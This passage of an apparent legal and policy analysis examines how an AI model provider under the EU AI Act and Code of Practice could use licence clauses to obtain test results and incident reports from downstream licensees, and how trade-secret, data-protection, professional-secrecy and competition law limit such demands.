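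A could also reduce the information it needs by restricting what customers may do. Measure 4.2 mentions adjusting licences as a way to limit a model's availability when its risks aren't acceptable. If A prohibits any connection to laboratory equipment, it no longer needs a description of every permitted laboratory product. It would still need a way to detect breaches, and the examples in Measure 3.5 include collecting information about breaches of use restrictions.

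The drafting history counts against any duty to use licence terms. The drafters deliberately removed a compulsory clause, so the AI Office would have a weak case if it treated every licence without one as a breach of the Code. But according to the change notes, the drafters rejected only a *general* requirement. The notes don't settle what a provider must do when no other method works. In that situation, the AI Office could conclude that A's monitoring cannot detect the changes it is supposed to detect, and leave A to choose the remedy. Recital (f) supports that approach because it recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

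The standard may also rise without an amendment. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at any given time. In Recital (a), signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice. If several large providers introduced reporting clauses and found them useful, A would have to explain why its own monitoring was adequate without one.

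The AI Office could settle the matter for particular supply routes by issuing guidance, since signatories accept that the Code must be interpreted in line with such guidance. Its October 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered how they monitor the use of their models. But neither company gives customers the weights of its most capable models, so their answers may not help much in deciding what to expect of a provider that does.

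## What can a licence require, and how can it be enforced?

A provider could quickly add a reporting duty to its licence without waiting for the AI Office. Anthropic, for example, can change its *Commercial Terms of Service* on 30 days' notice, or immediately in response to a change in the law. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms require customers to provide very little evaluation information. Both companies ask for more when a customer wants to use their most capable models for security work that their safeguards might otherwise block. Those arrangements are a useful starting point for a broader evaluation clause.

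### What do current licences require?

Anthropic's undated commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information "to support compliance with its Usage Policy", including requests to verify how they use the service. Anthropic (2024) already imposed this duty on customers who used Claude through Google's cloud. If company A had this term in its contract with company B, A could ask whether B's customer-service agent was helping anyone commit fraud. A would have a weaker claim to B's test results or user numbers if it had no doubts about B's compliance. B would also have to report a compromised account, but not the model itself falsifying a file.

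The same terms make customers responsible for evaluating whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review those outputs. This is the closest the terms come to requiring testing, and customers do not have to share the results.

OpenAI's Services Agreement, published in May 2025, requires customers to report unauthorised access to their account or the service. It lists no obligation to describe a product, report the model's failures or share tests. A newer version has applied since 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products. Customers who use OpenAI's agents must set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. If an agent makes a mistaken purchase, the customer must promptly raise it with the bank or payment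 provider, but the terms don't require a report to OpenAI.

Licences for published weights require even less. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires licensees to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, in which Meta asks people to "please report" violations and bugs that could lead to them. The policy also requires licensees to tell end-users about known dangers of their AI system, but it doesn't require them to tell Meta.

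The RAIL family ("responsible AI licences") attaches use restrictions to models that anyone can download. One example is the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence of 2022, which covered the first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The licence's flow-down clause requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions on the recipient. The clause covers only how people use the model and doesn't require them to report anything. Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence from 2004, doesn't restrict use. OpenAI chose it for its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025. People who distribute a changed version must mark the files they changed, but they don't have to tell the original developer.

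| Terms | Report incidents | Describe the use | Submit to audit | Test for safety or share results | Main remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Only account compromise and attacks | On reasonable request, to support policy compliance | No duty | Must evaluate outputs, but not share results | Suspension, or termination after 30 days to fix the breach |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement of May 2025 | Only unauthorised access | No duty among the customer obligations | No duty among the customer obligations | Must evaluate outputs, but not share results | Suspension, or termination after 30 days to fix the breach |
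| Llama 4 licence and use policy, April 2025 | Request only | No duty | No duty | No duty | Termination and deletion of the model |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, 2022 | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | The licensor may restrict use that breaks the licence |
| Apache 2.0, 2004 | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | Copyright claim |

### Information in exchange for access

OpenAI asks far more of security firms in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved organisations use its most capable models for work that could serve either attackers or defenders. The contract is in English and accompanies the Telugu version of the programme's application form. An applicant describes its organisation and intended use, guarantees that the description is correct, and must report any material change. Giving false information or failing to report such a change is a material breach of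 the contract.

Customers must also immediately report suspected unauthorised access and any use for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI can demand further documentation, impose new conditions or suspend access without a refund. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

Under these terms, the invented security-testing firm could let its own staff use the model but would need OpenAI's written consent to sell the model's capabilities to its 3,000 customers. OpenAI could make reporting test results a condition of that consent. Without such a condition, the firm would have to report an attack on a network it had no permission to test, but would not have to report that its agent had completed 31 of 100 hacking tasks, an unexpectedly high score.

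The application, which OpenAI has since renamed *Request Daybreak Access*, still requires applicants to be willing to provide more information before and after they receive access. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI decides on requests by considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, which has had three levels of access since 6 October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). One application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excludes organisations with zero-retention contracts and refers them to a sales representative, though the form may predate the October changes. A security firm may therefore have to choose between a promise that Anthropic won't store its prompts and having fewer of them blocked.

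These programmes offer customers something valuable in return for cooperating. But a firm has no reason to apply if its product works well enough with the ordinary model, or if it already holds the weights and can remove the safeguards itself. To get those firms to cooperate, a provider needs to make cooperation a duty in the licence.

### An evaluation clause for the security-testing firm

Suppose A is negotiating the licence for the weights with the security-testing firm. A wants to know about dangerous changes before the firm's customers start using them, but doesn't want a report on every bug fix. OpenAI's addendum refers to "material changes", which leaves the customer to judge what is material. A list would be clearer. For example, the licence could require the firm to notify A ten business days before it first sells the agent, adds a new type of tool, trains the model further, removes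 a human approval step or gives the agent ten times as many tokens per task.

A surprising test result should also trigger a report. The firm can recognise one only if A discloses its own score and method, so this part of the clause has to bind both sides. If A scored 12 out of 100 and the firm scored 22, the margin of error for the difference would be about:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.103

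The smallest gap that a test of this size can distinguish from chance is therefore about 10 points. The formula treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples, and comparing results task by task would usually detect somewhat smaller gaps. A also needs a trigger for its risk tier, because a score of 21 percent would cross the 20 percent line with a gap of only 9 points.

The firm would then tell A what types of tools the agent has, how many tokens it can use, how the firm trained it and how many customers run it. It would also give A the result for each task and the records of the runs. It could withhold the tools' code, its private attack techniques and its customers' names. For incidents and near misses, the clause can use the definitions in the Act and the Code, so that the firm doesn't have to write its own.

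The test standard should require the firm to test the agent it sells, with the same tools and budget, on an isolated network. The firm may have developed the agent using A's 100 tasks, so A should choose new ones. If the firm runs the test on its own computers, it will see those tasks too, and A can't safely use them again. A could instead test the finished agent through an account. A would then learn what the agent can do, and the firm wouldn't have to hand over its tools.

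A should pay for the tests it orders, because they help A meet its own legal duty and A decides how large they are. If each of 100 tasks uses up to 50 million tokens and a million tokens cost €2 to process, one round costs at most:

100 × 50 × €2 = €10,000

Three attempts per task would raise the cost to €30,000, plus staff time. The firm would pay for its own notifications and any retest needed because it misdescribed the agent.

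The clause also needs different deadlines for incidents and tests. Since A may have only two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure, the firm should send a short notice within 24 hours of discovering it and a fuller account within ten days. A deadline of 20 business days for requested tests would match the period the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The firm should keep run records for at least a year so that A can investigate later.

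### Who may see the answers, and who else must report?

An ordinary confidentiality clause could prevent A from using the firm's answers. Under Anthropic's standard terms, each side may use the other's confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its duties under the contract, and may disclose it outside its staff, agents and advisers only if the law or a court requires it. Disclosure in response to a formal Commission request probably meets that condition. It's less clear whether including test results in a Model Report does, because the Code is voluntary. The evaluation clause should therefore expressly allow A to use the answers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and to share them with the AI Office and with independent evaluators who accept the same confidentiality terms.

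The licence should also prohibit A from using the firm's test records for anything other than evaluation. A may sell its own security agent, and the firm will worry that the records will help A improve it. A could restrict the records to its evaluation team, ban their use for training or sales, and delete them after a fixed period.

But confidentiality must not stop the firm from warning others. This problem arose in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws. The partners had asked for confidentiality protections, which became part of their agreements (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). The US congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Gizmodo, *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*). In May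 2026, Anthropic confirmed that partners could share what they found with other companies, authorities, the public and the press. The October update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) moves the partners into one of the three levels of the company's verification programme.

The firm's 3,000 customers have no contract with A, so the clause should require the firm to collect information from them. Each customer would have to report incidents to the firm within a day, and the firm would forward the serious ones to A without naming the customer. A would contact a customer directly only if the firm had failed to investigate. A customer that let another company use the agent would have to impose the same duty on that company. The RAIL licences already pass on their restrictions this way, and their wording needs little change to cover incident reports.

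A could appoint an independent expert to carry out the audit once a year, and again if it had specific grounds for suspicion. The expert would compare the agent's actual tools with the firm's description and tell A only whether they matched. Companies accept comparable checks elsewhere. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require subcontractors to document how they deal with risks and to show on request that a customer approved a transfer of its data. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement also lets customers request a copy of OpenAI's security audits once a year. A would be asking the firm for something similar in return.

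The remedies should become more severe in stages. If a report is late, the firm might get ten days to correct the problem, then pay an agreed sum for each day after that. A could then withhold new model versions. If the firm lied or refused a test after a serious incident, A could terminate the licence and require the firm to delete the weights and have an officer confirm the deletion in writing.

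### How would the clause change for a small licensee?

A two-person company that builds a spell checker on A's interface can't run hacking tests and has little to report. It could sign the same basic clause, but most of the duties would apply only if it connected the model to something on a short list, such as laboratory equipment or network-scanning tools.

| Term | Security-testing firm | Small licensee |
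|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed changes, surprising results, requests from A | A tool or use on the short list, or a serious incident |
| Information | Tools, budget, training, customers, test records, incidents | One-page description, confirmed once a year |
| Test standard | The agent as sold, on new tasks | None, though A may test the product itself |
| Who pays | A for tests, the firm for notifications | A for everything beyond the form |
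| Deadline | 24 hours for incidents, 20 business days for tests | Three business days for incidents, 30 days for questions |
| Confidentiality | Evaluation team, AI Office and approved evaluators | The same |
| Permitted use | Systemic risk only | The same |
| Flow-down | Customers report incidents to the firm | A contact address for users |
| Audit | Yearly, and on suspicion | Written questions, on suspicion only |
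| Remedies | Agreed payments, no new versions, termination | Reminder, then loss of the listed tools |

If 2,000 small licensees each spend half an hour a year on the form, the total is 1,000 hours. That isn't negligible, but A would learn which few of them deserve closer attention. A two-person company might also misunderstand the questions and answer them wrongly. A could reduce that risk by filling in what it already knows from its logs and asking only for corrections.

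A licensee's small size alone is a poor reason to use the lighter version of the clause. Two people could build a dangerous security agent, and the full clause would then be appropriate even if A had to pay for all of it.

### Suspending access, directly or through a reseller

When the model runs on A's servers, A can enforce the clause without going to court. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is violating its policies or certain other terms. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement allows OpenAI to suspend a customer for any violation, normally after trying to notify them. Termination for breach is slower because both contracts give the customer 30 days to fix the breach.

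Anthropic can also end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A provider with that right could threaten to stop supplying the model unless the customer describes its product, even if the contract has no reporting clause. That threat gives the provider considerable power over a company whose only product depends on its model.

However, if A suspends B's access because B is late with a report, 40 banks lose their customer-service agent. OpenAI's agreement requires reasonable efforts to keep a suspension in a security emergency as narrow as possible. A might similarly respond to a missing report by first blocking the risky tool or stopping B from adding new customers.

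Enforcement is more complicated when customers buy through a reseller. They usually still have a contract with the provider. For instance, OpenAI's cyber addendum attaches to a version of its agreement for customers on Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government bodies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft are an agreement between the buyer and Anthropic. But on a service such as Bedrock, the cloud company manages the accounts and the servers.

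Databricks, a cloud data platform, lists the licences of the models it offers and makes its customers responsible for following them. Customers can see their duties, but this arrangement gives the model's developer no way to check whether they comply. So A needs a second contract that requires the reseller to forward A's requests, identify a customer when A has grounds for concern and suspend an account within a set time.

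Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* show that a provider can obtain more information even when customers use its models through a cloud company. Anthropic normally has no technical access to what customers do on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. But it may designate models as "Covered Models", and customers who use them agree that Anthropic may keep and review their inputs, outputs and other usage data. This overrides any zero-retention agreement and also applies on cloud platforms, where customers must confirm to the cloud company that they agree.

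A could use the same method for its most capable models. It would get records of the agent's requests and the model's answers, without relying on anyone to report them. It would still need the firm to explain what happened outside the model, such as whether a person stopped an attack in time.

### Proving a breach and claiming damages

If the firm reports nothing, A can't tell whether nothing happened. It would help if the firm declared each quarter that it had made no listed change and knew of no unreported incident. A could later prove that a specific statement was false, which is easier than proving that the firm knew about an event and failed to mention it.

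A could also buy the agent like any other customer and run its own tasks. By the earlier estimate, this would cost about €10,000 and could show that the agent performs much better than the firm reported. The results would be weaker evidence of what the firm knew. A may learn about new tools from product announcements, former employees and security researchers, but none of these is a dependable source.

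Even with proof, A may recover little. It would have to show that the missing report caused it a loss, and the main harm may fall on the public rather than on A. If the Commission fined A for a poor risk assessment, the firm would argue that A should have done its own tests. The fine might also count as indirect loss, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Those terms also limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for the duty to cover certain third-party claims. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a similar 12-month limit in OpenAI's current agreement.

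Suppose the firm pays A €400,000 a year and A suffers a €15 million loss because of a false declaration. Under a 12-month limit, A could recover at most:

€400,000 / €15,000,000 ≈ 2.7%

OpenAI's cyber addendum avoids this by removing the limit on liability. That may be reasonable for deliberate deception by a security company, but few small companies could accept unlimited liability for a late form. A fixed payment for each day of delay is more practical. At €5,000 a day, a report that arrived 20 days late would cost the firm €100,000, and A wouldn't have to calculate its loss. The sum must be defensible, because courts can reduce excessive penalties or refuse to enforce them.

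An order to hand over the information would often be more useful to A than money. Anthropic's terms let both sides seek such orders, but otherwise send disputes to arbitration. European customers arbitrate in Dublin, after up to 45 days of attempts to settle. A should therefore agree in advance on a faster procedure for incidents, such as having an expert decide within a few days whether the firm must answer.

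### Will a provider enforce the clause against a good customer?

A loses €400,000 a year if it drops the firm, and the firm may move to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Stricter enforcement mostly benefits people outside the contract. Some managers may also prefer not to press a customer for an answer, because A may have to update its Model Report or restrict the model once it receives a worrying report.

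Providers sometimes cut off important customers. In August 2025, *Wired* reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI because it believed OpenAI had broken its terms. But OpenAI was a direct competitor, and the dispute concerned commercial restrictions. The case shows that a provider can act quickly when its own business is at stake, but it is weak evidence that a provider would suspend a profitable customer for failing to report a near miss.

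A could limit its discretion by publishing the steps it will take after a missed deadline and giving the decision to its safety staff instead of the sales team. It could also report the number of overdue answers to the AI Office. If several providers used the same basic clause, customers would gain less by switching, but the providers would need to check that this coordination was lawful.

### Weights that the provider can't recall

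The security-testing firm holds the weights, so A can't switch off the firm's agent. If A terminates the licence, the firm must stop using the model, but A needs the firm's cooperation or a court to enforce this. Even then, A can't easily verify that no copy remains on a backup disk. A has some practical leverage because the firm probably wants the next version. That leverage grows if models improve quickly and disappears if the firm is satisfied with the version it has.

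Licences are even harder to enforce when the weights are published. Meta required people who downloaded Llama 4 from Hugging Face to complete a form and accept the licence (Meta, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, 2025). A provider can use such a form to identify the first person to download a copy, but not those who receive it afterwards. Users also can't edit their answers after submitting them, so the form records only what they told Meta on the day of the download.

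In November 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised because its policy prohibited military applications, but it could not stop the use by closing an account, since the researchers did not need one to run the model. Outsiders found out because the researchers had described their work in academic papers. A user who publishes nothing could break the same rule without anyone noticing.

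Whether a licence binds people who never agreed to it depends largely on copyright. Anyone who copies protected software needs permission, so a developer can sue someone who ignores the licence's conditions, even if the two have never dealt with each other. A US federal appeals court accepted this for free software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

It's doubtful whether EU copyright protects a model's weights. It covers a work only if the work is its author's own intellectual creation, as the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009). People choose a model's architecture and training data, but an algorithm calculates its billions of weights. A provider might argue that its staff's choices shaped the weights, but a court could find that nobody expressed anything creative in them.

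The EU's separate right for databases may not protect model weights either. It protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, but in *British Horseracing Board* (2004) the Court of Justice excluded investment in creating the data, and training looks more like creation. Trade-secret law protects weights that A gives to the firm in confidence, but not weights that A has published.

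If copyright doesn't apply, A can still enforce its contract against the firm or anyone else who accepted the terms before downloading, but it may have no claim against a person who received a copy from a friend. A reporting duty is especially hard to enforce against that person because it requires them to do something, while copyright mainly lets A prohibit copying. Even a valid copyright might not let A demand a report.

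### Do licence terms survive when people pass a model on?

Two large studies suggest that licence terms often don't carry over when a model is reused. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they removed restrictive terms in 35.5 percent of cases by releasing the result under a permissive licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found among 1.86 million models that derived models often moved from restrictive commercial licences to more open ones, in many cases against the original terms.

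Both studies compared the licences that people declared in public. They didn't investigate whether anyone used a model for a prohibited purpose, and they couldn't see products sold privately under negotiated contracts. The security-testing firm has lawyers and a named counterparty, so it would probably do better than a hobbyist who chooses "Apache 2.0" from a menu. For published weights, though, the results are bad news for a flow-down clause. If one transfer in three dropped the clause, independently of the others, the share of third-hand recipients who still received it would be:

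(2/3)³ ≈ 30%

That calculation covers only whether the duty reaches the recipient. Some of the remaining 30 percent wouldn't read it, and others would ignore it. Automated licence checks on platforms such as Hugging Face could reduce accidental omissions, but they can't detect whether a company has had an incident.

### Restricting the model when its risk is too high

A licence can also reduce risk without producing any information. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories must keep a model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, if its systemic risks aren't acceptable. The measure lists adjusted licences and usage restrictions as examples of ways to restrict availability.

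If the firm's test shows that the model has reached A's tier for cyberattacks, A could limit hacking tools to approved companies, require proof that a customer owns the network it tests, or prohibit resale. For customers on its interface, A can combine these terms with technical blocks. To impose them on the firm, A needs a right to change the licence after delivery. Otherwise, the firm could insist on its original contract until the licence expired. OpenAI has such a right under its cyber addendum, which lets it make continued access conditional on accepting additional requirements.

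A can't change the terms of copies already published under Apache 2.0, because that licence is irrevocable. It could release the next version under stricter terms, but people who wanted to avoid them could keep using the old one. A therefore has to decide before it publishes the weights which restrictions it may need.

Restrictions on who may receive a model have limits too. The Llama 4 use policy does not grant individuals and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. But end-users may still use products that contain those models, so a company outside the EU can build such a product and sell it in the EU. If the risk came from such products, a restriction under Measure 4.2 would need to cover them as well as direct licensees.

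### Can an open-source licence require reports?

A reporting duty conflicts with the usual meaning of free and open-source software. Under the Free Software Foundation's definition, users must be free to make changes to a program and use them privately "without even mentioning that they exist", and to publish their changes without notifying anyone in particular. A licence that made the security-testing firm report each new training run to A would fail both conditions.

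Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts a provider from some duties only if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Recital 102 accepts licences that require users to credit the model's original provider and to use identical or comparable terms if they distribute it, but doesn't mention a duty to report back.

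The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 likewise reject licences that limit a model to research, forbid commercial use or impose conditions above a certain number of users. The Llama 3 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate agreement (ConductAtlas, *Llama Community License Agreement*). The OSAI Index (2025), which rates the openness of AI models, notes that the Llama 4 licence isn't a recognised open-source licence.

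A court or the Commission would probably regard a general duty to report serious incidents as incompatible with a free and open-source licence. The guidelines leave room for narrow, proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public. This exception concerns restrictions on use, whereas a reporting duty makes people do something for the provider in return for permission to use the model. A provider could still argue that a duty to report is less intrusive than a ban.

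For a model with systemic risk, this conflict doesn't affect A's duties under Article 53, because such models don't qualify for the exemption. If A added the reporting duty, it would lose only the open-source label and some developers who refuse to build on models without it. A less capable model could lose the exemption, but its provider doesn't have to assess systemic risk and has less need for the reports.

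The difficult case is a model just below the threshold. Suppose A publishes it under Apache 2.0 and the Commission later designates it as posing systemic risk because licensees have found new ways to use it. A must then assess those uses but can't add a reporting duty to the copies already in circulation. It can invite licensees to report voluntarily, as Meta does, or offer an incentive, such as early access to the next version.

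## Which other laws limit what a provider may demand?

The AI Act doesn't oblige the security-testing firm to tell company A anything about its agent, but the firm can promise to do so in its licence. Companies may generally agree to more than a statute requires, so a demand isn't unlawful just because it goes beyond the Act. The limits on what a model provider may ask of its customers come from other laws, not from Article 53 or Article 55.

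Most of those limits depend on whose interests the information affects. The firm can agree to share its own secrets, but it can't sign away the privacy of people who appear in its agent's records, a hospital's duty of confidentiality to its patients, or the public's interest in competition between A and the firm. Rules on unfair terms protect the firm itself, mainly when it had no real chance to negotiate.

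### Does the AI Act keep a licensee's answers confidential?

Articles 53(7) and 55(3) of the Act mainly protect A's own secrets when A hands its documentation to the AI Office, rather than what a licensee tells A. Article 53(7), in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to any information "obtained pursuant to this Article, including trade secrets". Article 55(3), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, applies the same rules to the duties for systemic risk. Neither article entitles A to obtain anything from a licensee, so when a licensee sends A a test result, A obtains it under the licence.

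Article 78 might still bind A directly, but the point is unsettled. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* covers the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (which certify products) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". Read broadly, that includes a provider that assesses its model because Article 55 requires it to. The European Commission's *Recital 167* supports this reading by referring to "all parties involved", but it also supports a narrower one, because it gives cooperation between competent authorities as the reason for the rule. An outside expert whom the AI Office appoints fits that purpose better than a company that collects reports from its customers.

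Even the broad reading would leave the firm poorly protected. Under Article 78(2), only authorities must limit their requests to strictly necessary data, store the data securely and delete it promptly. Article 78 doesn't specifically stop A from using the firm's results to improve its own security agent, and it gives the firm no procedure for claiming compensation. The firm therefore has to rely on its contract with A and on trade-secret law.

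If A later forwards the results to the AI Office, Article 78 does require the Office to protect their confidentiality. But authorities can still issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

### Trade secrets

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 treats information as a trade secret if people in the relevant trade don't generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The firm's private collection of attack techniques almost certainly qualifies. A bare list of tool types probably doesn't, since competitors could guess most of it, but the definition also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of well-known components. A high test score is a doubtful case because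 the firm would rather advertise it, while a list of the tasks on which its agent fails would be more valuable to rivals.

The directive doesn't stop A from asking for any of this. Under Article 4, acquiring a secret is unlawful only without the holder's consent, and the firm consents when it signs the licence. But if the licence restricts the results to risk evaluation and A's sales team uses them, A breaches both the contract and trade-secret law, and the firm can seek an injunction and damages.

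Without such restrictions, the firm might even lose trade secret protection, because a company that gives its techniques to a potential competitor without confidentiality terms will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to protect them.

The firm's agent also discovers other companies' secrets, such as unrepaired weaknesses in a factory's network. Security testers usually promise their customers not to reveal these, so the firm would be acting unlawfully if it passed them to A. Under Article 4(4), A would also be acting unlawfully if it knew, or ought to have known, that the firm was breaking its promise. A could hardly claim not to have known, because such promises are routine.

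Article 5 excuses people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, or who protect a legitimate interest that the law recognises. The firm might rely on this to warn A about an imminent attack, but the exception is a weak basis for routine quarterly reports.

The directive helps A in one respect, because Article 3 allows anyone to observe, study and test a product on the public market. A may therefore check the firm's reports by buying and testing the agent, unless the firm's terms of sale validly forbid this.

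### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. That includes most conversations with a bank's customers. It also includes many records of an attack on a company's network, because these records can contain employees' names, emails and passwords. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, data-protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the EU kept this rule when it reworded the article in July 2026. A's duty to assess systemic risk therefore doesn't override the GDPR.

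The European Union's legislature took the same view of monitoring for misuse in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It suggested that providers who keep control of a system could track misuse that produces non-consensual intimate images, but said they must do so "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law".

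The GDPR gives different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which use it on a controller's behalf. When a customer of bank C chats with company B's agent, which runs on provider A's servers, C is normally the controller, and A and B are processors. A and B may then use the conversation only on C's instructions. If A rereads the conversation to assess its own model, Article 28(10) makes A a controller for that use, because A chose the purpose. A then needs its own legal basis, and C needs one for letting A have the data. A contract between A and B can't provide either legal basis.

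The GDPR offers several legal bases, but few suit A:

- Consent is hard to collect, because A usually has no contact with the people concerned.
- The contract basis covers only contracts with the person whose data it is, so A's licence with B doesn't count.
- A could argue that Article 55 is a legal obligation that requires the data. But Article 55 doesn't mention collecting personal data from licensees, and a legal obligation must be reasonably specific to serve as a basis. This point is unsettled.
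- Legitimate interest is the most promising. A must have a lawful interest, need the data for it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

Preventing large-scale harm is a strong interest. A provider's demand will more often fail because it is unnecessary, since the provider can usually learn what it needs from a summary, a test on invented data or a small sample. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation leads to the same result, since it allows only data that is adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires.

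C collected the conversations to help its customers, and the principle of purpose limitation also requires any later use to be compatible with that purpose, unless the customers consent or a specific law allows it. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the safeguards. Checking whether the agent behaved dangerously is fairly close to the original purpose, and closer than training A's next model would be.

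For health data and other sensitive data, a legitimate interest isn't enough, and A needs one of the GDPR's narrower exceptions. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added an exception in Article 4a, but it covers only detecting and correcting bias and forbids giving the data to other parties, so A can't use it to obtain patients' records from a licensee.

A breach of the GDPR can lead to an order to stop processing the data, claims for compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If A stores the data outside the EU, it must also follow the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

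Teichmann points out that the AI Act's own logging requirements raise a related problem, because audit trails store personal data. Teichmann calls for joint guidance from AI and data-protection authorities.

### Would removing the names be enough?

The firm could replace names with codes and keep the key, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned an EU banking agency that had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that such data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people. But it held that the agency's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them, which it could because it had the key.

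If A can't identify anyone in the coded records, the GDPR may not apply to A's use of them. It still applies to the company that sends them, which needs a legal basis and has to tell people that A may receive their data. Coding also works better for tables than for conversations, because a person may mention their employer, illness and street in a conversation.

A second EU reform, also called the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and added rules on pseudonymisation. The reform is not yet law, and negotiations with the European Parliament can start only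 when the Parliament has agreed its own position.

*Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, describes a draft Article 29a that would write the main points of the *SRB* ruling into the GDPR. A draft recital would recognise that developing and deploying an AI model may be a legitimate interest. The presidency declined to put this in a separate article, partly because a separate article might prejudge how interests are balanced in individual cases.

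A provider could argue that evaluation is part of developing or deploying a model, but the evaluation would still have to pass the tests of necessity and balance. The Parliament seems unlikely to remove those tests. A joint draft report from two of its committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

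### Banks, hospitals and law firms

Some of the firm's 3,000 customers have stricter duties of secrecy, which mostly come from national law and differ from country to country. Austria and Luxembourg make it a crime to breach banking secrecy, whereas in Germany a private bank's duty of secrecy rests mainly on its contract with the client.

Section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes doctors, lawyers and members of several other professions with up to a year in prison or a fine for revealing a patient's or client's secret. Since 2017, they may share secrets with outside companies that help them in their work, such as cloud services, but only as far as that help requires. Those companies can commit the same offence if they pass the secrets on.

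A hospital can therefore let the firm test its network, even if the agent comes across a patient's file. But A doesn't help the hospital treat anyone when it evaluates its own model, so the exception probably doesn't cover sending the file to A. German courts haven't decided this for AI evaluations. If they agreed that the exception doesn't apply, a licence term requiring the file to be sent to A would be void under German law, because sending it would be a crime. The patient could consent, but asking every patient in a hospital's records is impractical.

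B also takes on these duties through its contracts with customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to cover the confidentiality of data in their contracts with technology suppliers. If bank C forbids B to share the bank's data and A's licence requires B to share it, B must break one of the contracts. B should therefore check its customers' contracts before it accepts a reporting clause, and A should exempt anything that B may not lawfully disclose.

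### When the provider is also a competitor

Many model providers sell products that compete with those of their licensees. If A offers its own security agent, the firm's reports go to a rival. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can restrict it. Prices, customer lists, sales figures and plans for new products carry the most risk, because a company that knows them can adjust its own plans instead of competing. Prohibited terms are void, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

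A supplier and its customer also need to exchange information, and EU competition law allows for that. The Commission's 2022 exemption for supply agreements covers some exchanges between suppliers and distributors that compete with each other, if the information is directly related to the agreement and necessary to improve production or distribution. It's unclear whether the exemption helps A, because the firm builds its own product rather than reselling A's, and information for a risk assessment doesn't obviously improve production or distribution.

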